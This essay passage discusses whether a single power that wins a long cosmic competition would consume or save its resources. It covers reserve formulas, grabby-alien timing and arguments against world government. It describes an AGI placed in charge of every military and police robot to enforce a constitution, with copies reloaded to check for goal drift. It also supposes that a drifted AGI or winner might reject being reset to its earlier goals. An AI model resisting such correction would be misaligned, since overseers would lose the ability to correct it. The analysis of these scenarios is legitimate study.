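Assadi does not assign probabilities. Someone who gives each way out a 50% chance if the earlier ones fail gets at least 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would need to be nearly 80% confident of each. The calculation leaves out futures in which humanity dies out first.

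### Why the winner might hold back

If one power wins, no rival can gain on it when it spends resources on what it values, so the treadmill argument no longer applies. But it may still fear its own armies, officials and colonies.

Carlsmith questions whether anyone could prevent dangerous competition from starting again. Selection happens at many levels at once, and it is unclear whether a ruler would have to stop all of it. Colonies make prevention harder. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a world government would find distant colonies very hard to control because messages and ships would take so long to reach them. A single colony that escaped could fill the galaxy with competitors and undo everything the government had achieved. The government might therefore ban settlement beyond a distance it could manage. Confining people to the solar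 system would limit the government to one of the galaxy's 100 billion stars.

William MacAskill is more confident that a ruling power could keep control. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, he suggests that the ruler could train an AGI, which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. The AGI would understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, and the ruler would put it in charge of every military and police robot. The ruler would store copies in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. Later versions might drift as they learned, so the ruler would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

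The population need not be a threat either. If a ruler can choose the preferences of the beings it creates, it can create subjects who will never rebel and would not need to watch them. MacAskill presents this as a danger, but it would also free resources for consumption. All of this depends on giving the AGI the intended goals.

The winner might also save its resources because it could be wrong about physics. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a future discovery will let it get 1,000 times as much from the same store of matter. On average, a unit of matter saved for that possibility is worth about 11 units used now. But errors can also make an owner wait too long. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right about entropy, a civilisation that slept for 270 billion years because it accepted the original case for aestivation would have gained almost nothing by waiting.

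Finally, the winner may need time to decide what is worth having. *How to make the future better* recommends keeping options open in space, because the first allocation of its resources could shape the future for a very long time. Without rivals, the winner would lose little by waiting, since a million years of delay loses only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies by Ord's figures. It could also consume some of its income in the meantime, because most of the starlight that goes unused during those years is lost anyway.

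### How large a reserve to keep

The winner can guard against some of these dangers by setting resources aside. Suppose it keeps a fraction f of everything it owns for defence and repairs, and consumes the rest if it survives. Without a reserve, it has a chance p₀ of losing everything first. A reserve reduces that chance to p₀e^(−kf), where k measures how well reserves work. The winner expects to consume

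(1 − f) × (1 − p₀e^(−kf))

A larger reserve makes survival more likely but leaves less to enjoy. The best reserve balances the two, which happens when

p₀e^(−kf) × [1 + k(1 − f)] = 1

The table shows the results when p₀ is 50%.

| Effectiveness of reserves (k) | Best reserve | Remaining chance of loss | Expected consumption, as a share of everything owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 2% | 92% |
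| 5 | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| 2 | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If reserves work well, a small one is enough, but if they work badly, the winner is better off accepting the danger and consuming everything. The best reserve is largest when reserves work moderately well, but with p₀ at 50% it never exceeds about 19% of the winner's resources. Even if the winner were certain to lose everything without a reserve, it should never set aside more than half.

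Reserves grow much larger if the winner thinks defeat would be worse than having nothing, for example because it fears that whoever defeated it would use its resources to cause suffering. With k at 5, the winner should keep everything in reserve if it considers defeat 60 times as bad as full consumption would be good. With k at 50, that threshold rises to about 2 × 10²⁰ times.

A long future has a similar effect. The formula treats the danger as a single event, but a power that lives on a yearly income faces it again every year. Suppose it loses everything at a rate of 1% a year without guards, and spending a fraction f of its income on guards multiplies this rate by e^(−kf). Let g be its discount rate plus the yearly rate of any disaster that guards can't prevent. Its expected consumption over the whole future, with later years discounted, is then proportional to

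(1 − f) / (g + 0.01e^(−kf))

| g | Best yearly spending on guards if k = 50 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 72% |
| 0.0001% | 26% | 80% |
| 0 | 98% | 80% |

In the last row, the owner does not discount and guards can prevent every disaster. The owner then does best to keep spending more on guards to survive longer, even though this leaves little to enjoy each year. With k at 50, it consumes only 2% of its income but can expect to survive for an extremely long time. Adding a yearly risk of just one in 10,000 that guards can't reduce lowers the best spending on guards to 17% of income, because preventing one kind of disaster is less useful when another will probably come first.

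In both models, the danger does not react to the reserve. If the danger comes from a rival that arms in response, the winner is back in an arms race.

### Civilisations that may already be on their way

A power that rules everything within its reach may later meet a rival. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate when this might happen. They model *grabby* civilisations, which all expand steadily at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and disappear only if another grabby civilisation displaces them.

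The model starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. Advanced life probably has to pass through several unlikely steps, such as the origin of life. If there are n such steps, a planet's chance of completing them all within a given time rises with the nth power of that time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, so most advanced life should appear far later than humanity did. Hanson and his co-authors explain humanity's early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space in which later ones could arise.

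The researchers then estimate three numbers:

- **The power n.** The timing of events in the Earth's history suggests a value between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle estimate.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** The researchers treat today's date as typical of the dates when such civilisations begin.
- **How fast they expand.** By such dates, a third to a half of the universe already belongs to grabby civilisations. If they expanded slowly, astronomers should see huge altered regions in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers have time to see them coming. Because the sky looks empty, the researchers conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

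On these estimates, humanity's descendants would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, where n is 12 and civilisations expand at three quarters of the speed of light, half of the simulated waiting times fall between about 190 and 880 million years, and 1% are under 6 million years. Each civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as within reach.

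A singleton on this scale would therefore have neighbours. The model does not specify whether they fight or keep peaceful borders. Assadi acknowledges, crediting Lukas Finnveden, that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

The singleton would not have to save everything for that meeting. If it consumed all the Sun's light for 200 million years and only then began to arm, it would have used about 4% of what the Sun will give off over the next 5 billion years. But it could not postpone expansion in the same way, because a neighbour would take the galaxies it left unclaimed. Hanson points out that a government would be at a great disadvantage if it had banned colonies to protect itself from its own descendants.

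*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving signs that are visible from far away. Hanson and colleagues accept that they could not estimate the speed of expansion from current observations if its effects were that subtle. The argument from timing would remain, but humanity would not be surprisingly early if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than about 50 billion years. MacAskill guesses that there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

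### The case against a single power

Bostrom lists dangers of a singleton as well as benefits. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, others may overtake it, and its people can leave or copy what works elsewhere. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly objects that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its leaders could protect themselves simply by avoiding all change.

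Hanson thinks such a government might also decay. In the Overcoming Bias essay *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, that older firms grow more slowly, and that empires rise and fall. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, and do so much more than industries with very few. He asks which of these a world government would resemble. The evidence is mixed even for firms, since their chance of dying does not seem to depend on their age.

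Decay matters most while innovation is still possible. In another Overcoming Bias post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson argues that once innovation had run out, a world government would not need to be flexible and would only have to maintain its abilities and its control of the Earth. He thinks the most likely obstacle to humanity's expansion is a stable government of this kind that prevents anyone from leaving for other stars.

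He later worried more about a competent world government than a decaying one. *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, considers *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to choose goals by voting and policies by what betting markets expect to achieve those goals. A world government run this way might be very good at pursuing whatever goal it had. If the goal were to survive as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might keep them comfortable while their numbers shrank towards extinction. The residents would consume what they valued, but almost all the resources within reach would go unused.

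Carlsmith compares a power that suppresses future competitors to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to avert a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people tend to imagine the best version of such control but might get tyranny or stagnation. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith suggests that even a world of locusts might contain some good things. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. Constant competition might also produce a changing variety of ways of life. He suggests that people might view such a world much as they view wild nature, which some consider bad on balance and others consider mixed. Still, he thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that nobody should simply let competition run.

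### What the winner has come to want

A power that wins a long contest may no longer want what its founders wanted. Assadi points out that competition can change what agents value before anyone can end it. Digital minds might evolve to work harder and fear failure more, and Bostrom has suggested that they could lose conscious experience if it did not help them compete. If a single power then took control and ended competition, it would preserve these changes.

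Contests between savers favour agents who put off spending, and a long contest might turn this habit into a goal. A winner with that goal would keep saving even with no rivals and nothing more to gain, like the hoarder who bought everybody else's capital and consumed none of the output.

MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to change their own beliefs and preferences precisely. Some might make theirs permanent, for instance to prove their loyalty to a party or a religion. He thinks events this century, including the creation of AGI-enforced institutions and the settlement of space, could resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be. If so, people may get to choose lasting values early in the contest, while they still remember what they wanted the resources for.

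The same technology could help undo later changes. Assadi suggests that if an AGI's goals drifted, people could reset it to an earlier version. But the winner would have to want the earlier goals back, and if the contest had changed its values, it might regard those goals as mistakes it had outgrown.
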